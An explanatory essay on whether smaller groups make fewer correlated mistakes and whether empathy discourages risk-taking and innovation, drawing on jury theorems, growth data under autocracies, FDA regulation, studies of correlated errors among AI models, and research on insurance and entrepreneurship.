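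The causes also tend to occur together. An empire with cavalry usually has taxes, officials, productive farms and an organised religion, and each makes the others easier to sustain. Neighbouring societies copy and conquer one another, so a sample of a hundred societies may include only a few dozen independent histories, or fewer. Unlike the Danish mergers, which the government assigned, iron weapons and belief in gods were not assigned to regions by an outside authority.

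Historical databases also measure the size and organisation of societies more easily than cooperation. They record population, territory and levels of administration, but these figures don't distinguish people who pay tribute under threat from those who pay taxes willingly. The growth of empires is therefore good evidence that institutions can hold millions of people together despite the limits of empathy, but not that those people governed themselves.

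## Whether smaller groups make fewer correlated mistakes

Large states can hold together without governing well, so some people who favour smaller political units base their case on errors rather than empathy. Members of one large group tend to make mistakes together (correlated mistakes) because they share information, habits or a common authority. Many small groups may make different mistakes, so that some get things right when others go wrong.

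This argument combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others. A committee of five may judge better than an assembly of five hundred. A large body may judge better if it splits into subgroups and then combines their decisions. A world of many states may avoid disasters that would ruin a single world state, but a hundred small states gain little from being separate if they all copy the same bad policy.

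### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

The best-known mathematical result on the subject shows that larger groups can be more accurate. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that chooses by majority between two verdicts, one of them correct. He assumed that every juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that jurors err independently of one another. Under these assumptions, accuracy rises with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a jury of 5, 75% in a jury of 11 and 98% in a jury of 101. But if jurors are usually wrong, larger juries are less accurate. If each juror is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a jury of 101 is right only 16% of the time.

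Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors who vote in secret without ever speaking to one another can still make the same mistake, because they heard the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, most jurors will believe the lie, and adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. Jurors who are right in most trials may be wrong in most of the misleading ones. The entry describes a revised theorem that allows for this. It assumes that cases in which jurors have a 45% chance of being right are no more common than cases in which they have a 55% chance, and likewise for every other pair of chances equally far above and below 50%. Under that assumption, larger juries still do better, but they do not become infallible.

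The same problem affects numerical estimates, such as what a bridge will cost. Suppose that *n* people's errors average out to zero in the long run and have the same variance (the average squared error). Each pair of errors has a correlation of *c*, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs, each *c* times as large. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

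variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Adding people shrinks (1 − *c*)/*n* towards zero but leaves *c* unchanged. The crowd is therefore equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/*c*. The table shows this number for three levels of correlation.

| Number of judges | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
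|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size is no more accurate than five independent judges. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones.

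Correlation limits the advantage of a large group, but the figures in every column still rise with size, so a small group does better only if its members' errors are less correlated. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 do better than a million whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. But people in one town, who read the same local paper and work for the same few employers, may well make more similar errors than people from all over the country.

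Independent judges often disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, yet 61% of the time there are at least two advisers on each side. Frequent near-unanimity on hard questions may therefore be a sign of shared errors.

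### How a small group can beat a large one

*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) showed that a majority vote can be less accurate in a large group than in a small one. In its model, a group chooses between two options using two cues. Each member observes one cue separately, so errors in reading it are independent. The other cue looks the same to everyone, like a news report they have all read. Each member follows the independent cue with probability *p* and the shared cue otherwise, and the group chooses the option most members favour.

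When the shared cue is wrong, the only correct votes come from members who follow the independent cue and read it correctly. On average, these members make up a share *p* × *r* of the group, where *r* is the reliability of the independent cue. In a very large group, the actual share is almost exactly this average, so the group can overrule a mistaken shared cue only if *p* × *r* is above one half, or *p* > 1/(2*r*).

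Suppose the independent cue is right 70% of the time and the shared cue 50%. The threshold is then 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If members follow the independent cue 60% of the time, each has an 82% chance of voting correctly when the shared cue is right and a 42% chance when it is wrong. The table gives the majority's accuracy, averaged over both cases, for this and two other levels of reliance on the independent cue.

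| Group size | Members follow the independent cue 60% of the time | 75% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 65% | 70% |
| 5 | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| 101 | 53% | 85% | Nearly 100% |

The group of five does best only in the column below the threshold, where it beats a single person by just three percentage points. If members rely on their own observations 75% of the time instead of 60%, the accuracy of the group of 101 rises from 53% to 85%, a larger gain than any change in group size would produce.

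The small group does better because of luck, not because its members are more independent. In a group of five, more people than usual may happen to follow the independent cue, or those who follow it may happen to be unusually accurate, so the group sometimes avoids the shared mistake. In a group of 101, chance deviations are too small to help as often.

Small groups' advantage over large ones is also slight when the shared cue is good. If that cue is right 90% of the time and members follow the independent cue 60% of the time, accuracy is 78% for one person, 92% for a group of 11 and 91% for a group of 101. In a second model, Kao and Couzin studied a single cue whose reliability rises and falls for everyone at once, as when a current disturbs a smell in the water. The best group size in that model was usually either one or as large as possible.

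Kao and Couzin calculated that accuracy keeps rising with group size in only 31% of the possible combinations of cue reliability and reliance on the independent cue. They counted all combinations as equally common, so the figure does not estimate how often large groups do better in nature or politics.

Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) made a related argument in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* about committees, which face both easy and difficult decisions and often cannot tell in advance which is which. For example, 80% of a committee's decisions might be easy, with each member right 90% of the time, and the other 20% difficult, with each member right 40% of the time.

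| Committee size | Easy decisions | Difficult decisions | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 86% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% | 80% |

Five people already get nearly all the easy decisions right, so a larger committee does little better on those and much worse on the difficult ones. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, around five to seven randomly selected members are likely to outperform larger groups when decisions are a mix of easy and difficult. Many real committees are not much bigger. Galesic's lecture slides (2017) give typical sizes of 6 to 15 for juries and 5 to 12 for central bank boards. The team's 2018 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), reports that such mixtures occur in political, medical and financial decisions.

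The result differs from the revised jury theorem because the two rest on different assumptions. In the example, members have a 40% chance of being right on a fifth of all decisions and never have a 60% chance, a combination the revised theorem rules out. A small committee's advantage therefore depends on how often a modest majority is wrong compared with how often it is right. The committee would also have to be a random sample of the available experts, and few committees are. Galesic told the Santa Fe Institute that the findings are no reason to give up national elections, because voters often want different things and there may be no correct answer.

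### Subgroups and separate sources

A large body can also divide into subgroups that each hold a vote and then cast one vote in the final decision. This discards information, because the losing votes in each subgroup don't affect the final count. If nine people form three groups of three, four of them can win with two votes in each of two groups.

Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, found that dividing a group into subgroups loses information. This reduces accuracy when judgements are independent but can increase it when they are correlated, because a divided group behaves like a smaller one. In one simulation of 51 individuals, the most accurate undivided group would have had five members. The best way to divide all 51 was into one subgroup of 45 and six subgroups of one, which was as accurate as an undivided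 group of about 18. When the subgroups had to be equal in size, the best number of subgroups was roughly the square root of the group's size.

Dividing a group can improve its accuracy only slightly. Suppose 49 people each follow the 70% reliable cue 60% of the time and the shared coin-toss cue otherwise. A single vote of all 49 is right 56% of the time, and dividing them into seven groups of seven raises this only to 58%. But if each group has its own independent shared cue, accuracy rises to 81%. The extra gain comes entirely from having separate sources. On this reasoning, a country would benefit more from several independent news organisations than from voting districts whose residents all watch the same broadcast.

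Discussion within subgroups may also help by letting people correct one another. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five agree on answers. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging the initial answers of thousands of individuals. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports a similar benefit among groups of three AI models. But the audience had no stake in the answers, and people deciding whose taxes should rise may be less willing to accept correction.

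Groups can also spread errors through conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. Three actors were enough to produce nearly the full effect, but it weakened sharply if one of the actors dissented. So a village council is large enough for conformity, though a person in a city is more likely to find somebody else who disagrees. Kao and Couzin note that learning others' opinions can make a group more confident without making it more accurate.

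The closeness that helps small communities cooperate may also make their members' mistakes more correlated, because people who depend on their neighbours' approval have a reason not to question what their neighbours believe.

### Concentrated authority and volatile growth

A state's decisions depend on how many people hold power as well as on how many vote. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) compares a country's wealth to a fortune divided equally among investment managers. Suppose the owner picks managers at random from the same pool, they act independently, and their returns do not depend on how much each of them manages. The fortune then has the same expected value with one manager as with ten, but the standard deviation of its yearly return is 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as high with one. If the managers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps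 because they all went to the same school, the standard deviation is only 1.9 times as high with one.

Sah did not claim that centralised and decentralised states perform equally well on average in reality. A centralised state may gain from coordination, and its people may choose their few leaders more carefully. But coordination causes delays, and selection examinations may reward coaching instead of ability. One very bad ruler can also leave a country too poor or uncreditworthy to recover for many years.

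Almeida and Ferreira (2002) tested Sah's conjecture in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. They found that growth rates varied more under autocracy than under democracy, both between countries and over time within them, and that the best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. Bet On It's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports that the variance was 4.5 times as large in the dictatorships, so the standard deviation was about 2.1 times as large. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* found the same pattern in data on more than 180 polities going back to 1789.

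Monteforte, Temple and Millemaci (2023) provide newer figures in *Have autocrats governed for the long term?* They divided 1960 to 2019 into decades and compared countries that were democracies for a whole decade with those that were autocracies for a whole decade.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of country-decades | 289 | 439 |
| Average yearly growth | 2.09% | 1.28% |
| Standard deviation | 1.68 | 3.10 |
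| Slowest and fastest decade | −4.01% and 9.47% | −11.93% and 12.36% |

The averages differ, so these countries do not match Sah's simplified case, in which only volatility changes. Part of the gap in volatility reflects wealth. Without high-income countries, the standard deviation is still higher for autocracies (3.09) than for democracies (1.93). Autocracies may also falsify their growth figures.

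It is less clear that fallible rulers cause the volatility. Monteforte and colleagues found no support for the idea that it arises because some autocrats plan for the long term and others do not, and they regard the cause as unexplained. Stronger evidence that rulers matter comes from a 2005 study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken. According to Monteforte and colleagues, it found that growth changed after autocratic leaders died in office but not after democratic ones did. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) divided autocracies by how far power rests with one person. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Personalism and the returns to democracy* (2025), any shortfall in growth was concentrated in personalist regimes, while more institutionalised dictatorships grew about as fast as democracies.

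All of this supports dividing power, which does not require small states. The United States divides power among fifty states, two houses of Congress and independent courts, while Lee Kuan Yew, one of Sah's examples of a successful strong leader, ruled tiny Singapore. Many small dictatorships would make the world's average growth less volatile than one large dictatorship, but that would do little to help a person living under a bad dictator.

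### Policy experiments

Governments that decide separately can also learn from one another's mistakes. In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

A lesson that every state can use is a public good. Suppose a trial of a new welfare policy would cost a state $10 million and produce a lesson worth $4 million to each of ten states. The trial would be worth $40 million in total, but the state that paid for it would lose $6 million, so each state prefers to wait for another to go first. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that such free-riding can leave a federation with too little experimentation. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models a second problem, in which states discourage free-riding by choosing policies that would not suit the others,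 and their experiments become too different for them to learn much from one another. Paying states to run trials reduces the free-riding but requires a central government with money to spend.

States and towns may also copy others without learning from the results. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied antismoking policies in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008). They found that smaller cities were less able to learn from others' experience and more likely to copy other cities. If this holds for other policies, dividing a country into smaller units could reduce the number of independent decisions even as it adds governments.

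### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries that copying on a global scale is removing the variety that lets humanity correct its mistakes. Business methods vary within a society, so competition between firms can weed out the bad ones. But if nearly everyone in a society shares a harmful norm, Hanson argues, only competition with other societies can weed it out.

In Hanson's account, peasants once lived in many partly separate cultures, and famine, disease and war eliminated some of those with harmful norms. Now cultures are fewer and larger, their elites share many values, and societies rarely collapse. Norms and living conditions also change faster. Shared norms can therefore change for the worse with little to correct them, which Hanson calls cultural drift. His main example is fertility, which has fallen too low to replace the population in most rich countries. He expects groups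 that keep apart and have many children, such as the Amish, to make up a growing share of the population.

One reply is that competition between cultures was always slow. Records from New Guinea suggest that a beneficial custom takes centuries to spread this way. If so, competition could not have corrected harmful norms that took hold within a few generations, even when there were thousands of cultures. Hanson can answer that norms used to change more slowly, so a slow correction was enough. Nobody has measured how fast norms changed in enough past societies to settle this.

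People can also give up a norm because they notice its results, without their society dying out. Fertility is a hard case for this reply, since governments such as South Korea's have noticed the decline and spent heavily to reverse it, with little success. Another objection is that Hanson judges norms by whether they help a society survive and grow, not by whether they are good for people. A couple who want only one child may not be making a mistake, even if an ageing population later makes pensions harder to pay for.

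Fertility has fallen in places as different as Iran, Brazil and Singapore. Shared values could explain this, but so could city life, schooling and contraception, which affect many countries at once. Whatever the cause, fertility has fallen in small states too. The Amish, who have no state of their own, differ from their neighbours because they limit contact with them. Splitting up a large country would therefore do little to restore variety if people on both sides of the new border kept watching the same films and attending similar universities.

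### Shared AI models

People who live far apart could also make correlated judgements if they rely on the same AI models. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that even when each organisation is better off adopting the same algorithm, their decisions overall can be worse than if they had used separate, less accurate methods. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to correlated failures. Philosophers disagree about how much harm shared algorithms cause. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which focuses on hiring, doubts that a shared algorithm makes every employer more likely to reject the same person.

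Using several models may not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for correlated judges the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

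*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 questions about events that had already been decided. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. The comparison is rough because the figure for people comes from other research. Part of the correlation is also unavoidable, since two forecasters who sensibly put the chance of a coin landing heads at 50% will make identical errors on every toss.

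These results show that the models resemble one another, but they don't show that the models have made people more alike. Spiro tested whether models had influenced people's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but both were moving towards the true outcome, and after allowing for that Spiro found no significant influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models tested, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

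Evidence that people become more alike is clearer in creative work. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved individuals' work but made the results less diverse overall. Mixing people and models may preserve some variety. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found that errors were less similar in mixed groups of people and models than in groups of models alone. This benefit depends on people forming their own opinions before they see the model's answer.

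### When one mistake harms everyone

Independent decisions do not reduce the average number of mistakes. Suppose ten states each have a 10% chance of a disastrous error. The table compares states that err independently with states that always make the same decision.

| | Independent errors | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 65% | 10% |
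| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |

Independence is valuable if the harm stays within borders, because some states will almost certainly survive to help the others. But it makes disaster more likely if a single failure would harm everyone, as the escape of an engineered virus might.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The problem arises when several well-meaning people or states can each act alone in a way that affects them all. Whoever overestimates the benefit most is the most likely to act, so the group acts too often.

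For example, ten states might each consider spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Suppose the true value of spraying is −1, because its side effects outweigh its benefits, and each state's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single state has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that spraying is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82%. If the ten instead sprayed only when the average of their estimates was positive, the chance of wrongly spraying would be less than 0.1%, or about 3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.2.

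Bostrom and colleagues recommend that states in this position defer more readily to the group's judgement. Giving every state a veto would create the opposite error, because the most pessimistic of the ten could block an action that would help them all. A majority vote or a pooled estimate avoids both problems, but a state that disagrees with the result can still spray unless the others can stop it.

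## Whether empathy discourages risk-taking and innovation

Critics of empathy think it can stop a society from taking worthwhile risks. New drugs, machines and businesses help some people and hurt others, and a society that feels strongly for those who are hurt may reject risks that would benefit most of its members. It may also protect people from failure so well that they stop striving to succeed.

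Empathy could discourage or encourage risk-taking and innovation in several ways. Generous unemployment benefits, for example, might make people less ambitious, or they might make people readier to start a business.

### Visible deaths and unseen lives

In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation with a hospital system that needs a sales tax. Strangers would send money for the girl, but few people would give to prevent the slight increase in deaths that worse hospitals would cause. Nobody could trace those deaths to the missing tax. Economists call the girl's life an identified life and the unknown future patients' lives statistical lives.

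A drug regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has to weigh both kinds. It can make two opposite errors:

| | The drug does more good than harm | The drug does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator approves | Correct decision | Error: some patients die of the drug, and their families know it |
| Regulator rejects | Error: some patients die of the disease, and nobody knows whom the drug would have saved | Correct decision |

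Suppose that for every thousand patients, a treatment saves five who would have died and kills one who would have lived. Approving it saves a net four lives. But if the regulator counts a death from the drug as more than five times as bad as a death from the disease, it will reject the treatment. With 10,000 patients a year, rejection leads to 40 more deaths a year than approval would. A regulator that counts the visible deaths from the drug as three times as bad would approve this treatment but reject one that saves two people for each one it kills. The number of lives lost to this bias therefore depends on how many drugs have benefits only modestly greater than their harms.

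Critics of the FDA offer some evidence that it leans towards rejection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes a former commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could not find one case of Congress investigating a failure to approve a drug, though it had often held hearings to criticise approvals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* describes how Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor found the evidence compelling but refused to sign because of worries about how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

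Both sources argue for lighter regulation, with anecdotes chosen to support it. The officials in these anecdotes feared blame, which is different from feeling too much empathy for patients. Public sympathy for victims might cause the blame, but the best-known experiments on sympathy for identified victims have not replicated well. Blame can also arise without much sympathy, because a death caused by a drug is easier to trace than a death caused by a drug's absence.

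Patients waiting for a drug can become visible too. *How have user fees affected FDA* (Olson, 2002) describes how AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained about slow reviews. Congress responded with a 1992 law that charged companies fees, which the FDA used to review drugs faster. Sympathy for identified people can therefore push a regulator towards risk as well as away from it.

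A case from 2025 shows both pressures within a few days. Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reports that the FDA asked the company to stop shipments after three patients who had received its gene therapies died of acute liver failure. Two of them were children with Duchenne who could not walk. The patient group PPMD (2025) said the halt had worried families, including those of children who could still walk, and asked the FDA to act quickly and openly. Fierce Biotech's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* reports that the agency recommended resuming treatment for patients who can walk ten days after its request. By then, investigators had concluded that the therapy did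 not cause the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). Shipments for patients who could not walk remained on hold. The halt may have been a reaction to visible deaths, but those deaths were also new evidence of the treatment's dangers, and an unemotional regulator would have responded to them too.

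To judge whether the FDA is too cautious, a researcher needs a standard that counts both errors. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive*, calculated one from data on how much harm each disease does. Regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance that a trial will make an ineffective drug look effective. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the chance that would minimise total harm to patients, including those in the trial itself:

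| Disease | Chance of approving an ineffective drug that minimises harm |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose by trying a drug that may not work, and too loose for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. If the limit came from excessive concern about deaths from drugs, it would probably be too strict for both. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the convention to other industries, particularly manufacturing, so it may reflect habit more than emotion. Their figures depend on how they weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against that of rejecting an effective one, and patients, companies and officials would weigh these differently.

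### Taking risks for other people

If empathy makes people cautious, they should take fewer risks when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves, especially if they care about the other person. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to choose between a safe and a risky option for themselves or for someone else.

Pavel Atanasov combined 28 results from 18 studies, with 4,784 participants. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), people were slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 when the choice could lead to a loss and about zero when it could only lead to gains.

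The larger meta-analysis by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, covered 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. The results depended on the type of decision:

| Type of decision | Studies | Difference in standard deviations | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 11 | −0.30 | Less risk for others |
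| Relationships | 8 | +0.57 | More risk for others |
| Financial | 31 | +0.04 | No clear difference |
| All | 49 | +0.01 | No clear difference |

The medical result gives the argument some support, although it shrinks to −0.19 after adjusting for studies that seem to be missing. People were also more cautious when choosing for others if every option was framed as a loss. But a new business or technology usually offers both possible gains and possible losses, and Batteux and colleagues found no significant difference for choices of that kind. Another meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that people took slightly more risk for others, by 0.10 standard deviations.

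Social norms may explain the pattern better than empathy does. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) tests the theory that people choosing for others follow what society values in that situation. In this theory, they will advise a friend to ask someone out, because people admire boldness in romance, but not advise the friend to skip a safety precaution. If the theory is right, a society's attitude to a particular risk holds back innovation, and that attitude can differ between medicine and business.

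Studies that vary how close people are to the person they are choosing for give mixed results. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, people choosing between a certain and an uncertain amount of pain picked the certain option more often for a stranger than for themselves or their partner. If empathy caused the caution, they should have been most cautious for their partner. Atanasov found that people were more cautious for recipients with whom they had a reciprocal relationship, but the difference from other recipients was not statistically significant.

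Caution on another person's behalf may even be unkind. In *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, by Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), participants sampled several decks of cards to learn what each paid, then chose decks for themselves and for an anonymous partner. When a riskier deck paid more on average, people in the first experiment chose it for themselves 80% to 90% of the time but for the partner only 49% of the time. They were no more generous to the partner when the better-paying deck was just as safe as the alternative. Participants classed as prosocial chose much the same for both. The apparent caution came entirely from those classed as antisocial, who seemed to be choosing worse decks for their partners on purpose.

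Professionals show little sign of taking different risks for others than for themselves. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments in Norway with 1,337 people, including financial advisers and leaders at a hospital and a local government. Participants made hypothetical decisions about pension investments, layoffs or pay negotiations, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Neither their choices nor their reported emotions differed consistently between the two cases. Three of the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one Atanasov found.

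The closest evidence on empathy itself comes from moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, people with more empathic concern were less willing to accept the harm when someone had to inflict it in person, but empathic concern made no significant difference when the harm was impersonal. Regulators and legislators approve technologies at a distance, so this finding gives little reason to expect empathic officials to block them.

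### Cutthroat and cuddly capitalism

Empathy might also slow innovation by persuading voters to support taxes and benefits that narrow the gap between success and failure. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modelled this effect in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (2017), an earlier version of which had the title *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*

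In their model, entrepreneurs are more likely to innovate if they work hard, but nobody can observe how hard they work. A government can insure them against failure, but this weakens their incentive to work hard. The income gap between successful and unsuccessful entrepreneurs is large in a "cutthroat" society and small in a "cuddly" one. A country can also adopt technology that others invented.

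When the most advanced countries contribute most to technological progress, the model predicts that some countries will be cutthroat and others cuddly. They all grow at the same rate in the long run, because the cuddly countries adopt the cutthroat ones' inventions. The cuddly countries are poorer, but their people may be better off overall because they face less risk. If the cutthroat leader became cuddly too, growth would slow everywhere, so on this view Denmark can afford its welfare state partly because the United States has a smaller one.

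Critics have challenged both the model's main assumption, that a bigger gap produces more innovation, and the comparison between the Nordic countries and the United States. Mika Maliranta, Niku Määttänen and Vesa Vihriälä replied in 2012 that the Nordic countries do not look less innovative than the United States on suitable measures. Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Leaders and Followers* (2015) that social protection can make people more willing to take risks. The United States also has a larger home market, more venture capital and richer universities than any Nordic country, so its lead in a particular technology is weak evidence about the effects of its safety net.

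There is better evidence that taxes affect inventors. Ufuk Akcigit, John Grigsby and colleagues (2022), in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, found that higher taxes on personal and company income reduced the number of patents in US states. Part of the fall came from inventors moving to other states, which would matter less for a whole country. But Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, found that children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children whose parents had below-average incomes. They concluded that exposing more children to innovation could increase innovation more than cutting successful inventors' taxes. A society that supports poor families might therefore gain inventors, even if its existing inventors work somewhat less.

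Raising the income of people who fail is also different from lowering the income of those who succeed. Suppose someone can keep a safe job worth 55 or start a business that pays 100 if it succeeds. Hard work raises the chance of success from 20% to 50% but is unpleasant enough to count as a loss of 15. The choice depends on what the person receives after failing:

| Income after failure | Value of the business with hard work | Value without hard work | What the person does |
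|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 36 | Keeps the safe job |
| 45 | 57.5 | 56 | Starts the business and works hard |
| 60 | 65 | 68 | Starts the business but does not work hard |

In a simple example, people choose between a safe job and starting a business that could fail. With little protection against failure, nobody starts the business. Moderate protection produces the most innovation, and generous protection attracts people who make little effort. The example ignores the taxes that fund the protection and assumes that people care only about average outcomes. People who dislike risk would need more protection to leave the safe job.

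### Insurance against failure

Several governments have changed how much people lose when a business fails, which lets researchers measure the effect on risk-taking. In 2002 France let unemployed people who started a business keep their right to unemployment benefits. Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, found that many more people started firms after the change. The new firms were smaller at first but survived and grew about as well as earlier ones, so the insurance did not simply attract people with bad ideas. But the jobs they created displaced jobs in existing firms almost one for one. The economy gained mainly because the new jobs were more productive.

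Canada extended job-protected leave to a year for women who gave birth after a cutoff date at the end of 2000. *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?* (Joshua Gottlieb, Richard Townsend and Ting Xu, 2022) compared women who gave birth just before and just after that date. Those with the longer right to return to their old jobs were 1.9 percentage points more likely to become entrepreneurs. The effect was concentrated among women with more education and wealth, who may have had better ideas or more money to try them.

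Bankruptcy law provides a similar cushion by letting people who fail keep some of their property. U.S. states differ in how much of a home's value a bankrupt owner can keep. Wei Fan and Michelle White (2003), in *Personal Bankruptcy and the Level of Entrepreneurial Activity*, found that families were 35% more likely to own a business in states with unlimited protection than in states with little. John Armour and Douglas Cumming (2008), in *Bankruptcy Law and Entrepreneurship*, found that self-employment was also higher under more forgiving laws across 15 countries in Europe and North America.

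When a debtor keeps the house, however, lenders can lose money, and this affects how they lend. Jeremy Berkowitz and White (2004) found that small firms in states with unlimited protection for debtors' homes were more likely to be refused loans and paid higher interest on the loans they got. Geraldo Cerqueiro, Deepak Hegde and colleagues (2017), in *Debtor Rights, Credit Supply, and Innovation*, found that stronger protection for debtors reduced the number and average quality of small firms' patents. Stronger protection may therefore lead more people to start businesses while leaving fewer firms with the money to invent. Most new businesses are not innovative, so a rise in self-employment is weak evidence of a rise in innovation.

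The difference between unemployment insurance and bankruptcy law may come from who pays. Unemployment benefits are paid from general contributions, so they don't make a bank's loan riskier, whereas a law that lets debtors keep their homes does.

The timing of rewards also matters. Gustavo Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, showed mathematically that the best contract for encouraging people to explore new ideas tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Florian Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a simulated lemonade stand under different pay schemes. Participants explored more and found better strategies when their pay depended only on the later rounds than when it depended on every round or was a fixed wage, the most protective scheme.

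None of these studies measured empathy. People may vote for unemployment insurance because they feel sorry for the unemployed, but also because they might lose their own jobs.

### Helping inside organisations

Kindness could also slow innovation within a firm by making it easier to carry on as before. In *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*, Brahm and Poblete (2024) built a model of an organisation whose members each choose between working out a new method alone and copying a colleague. Working out a method takes more effort than copying but always produces one that suits current conditions. Copying fails if conditions have just changed, and members cannot be sure whether they have. Members can also make an effort to help those who copy them, which makes copying easier.

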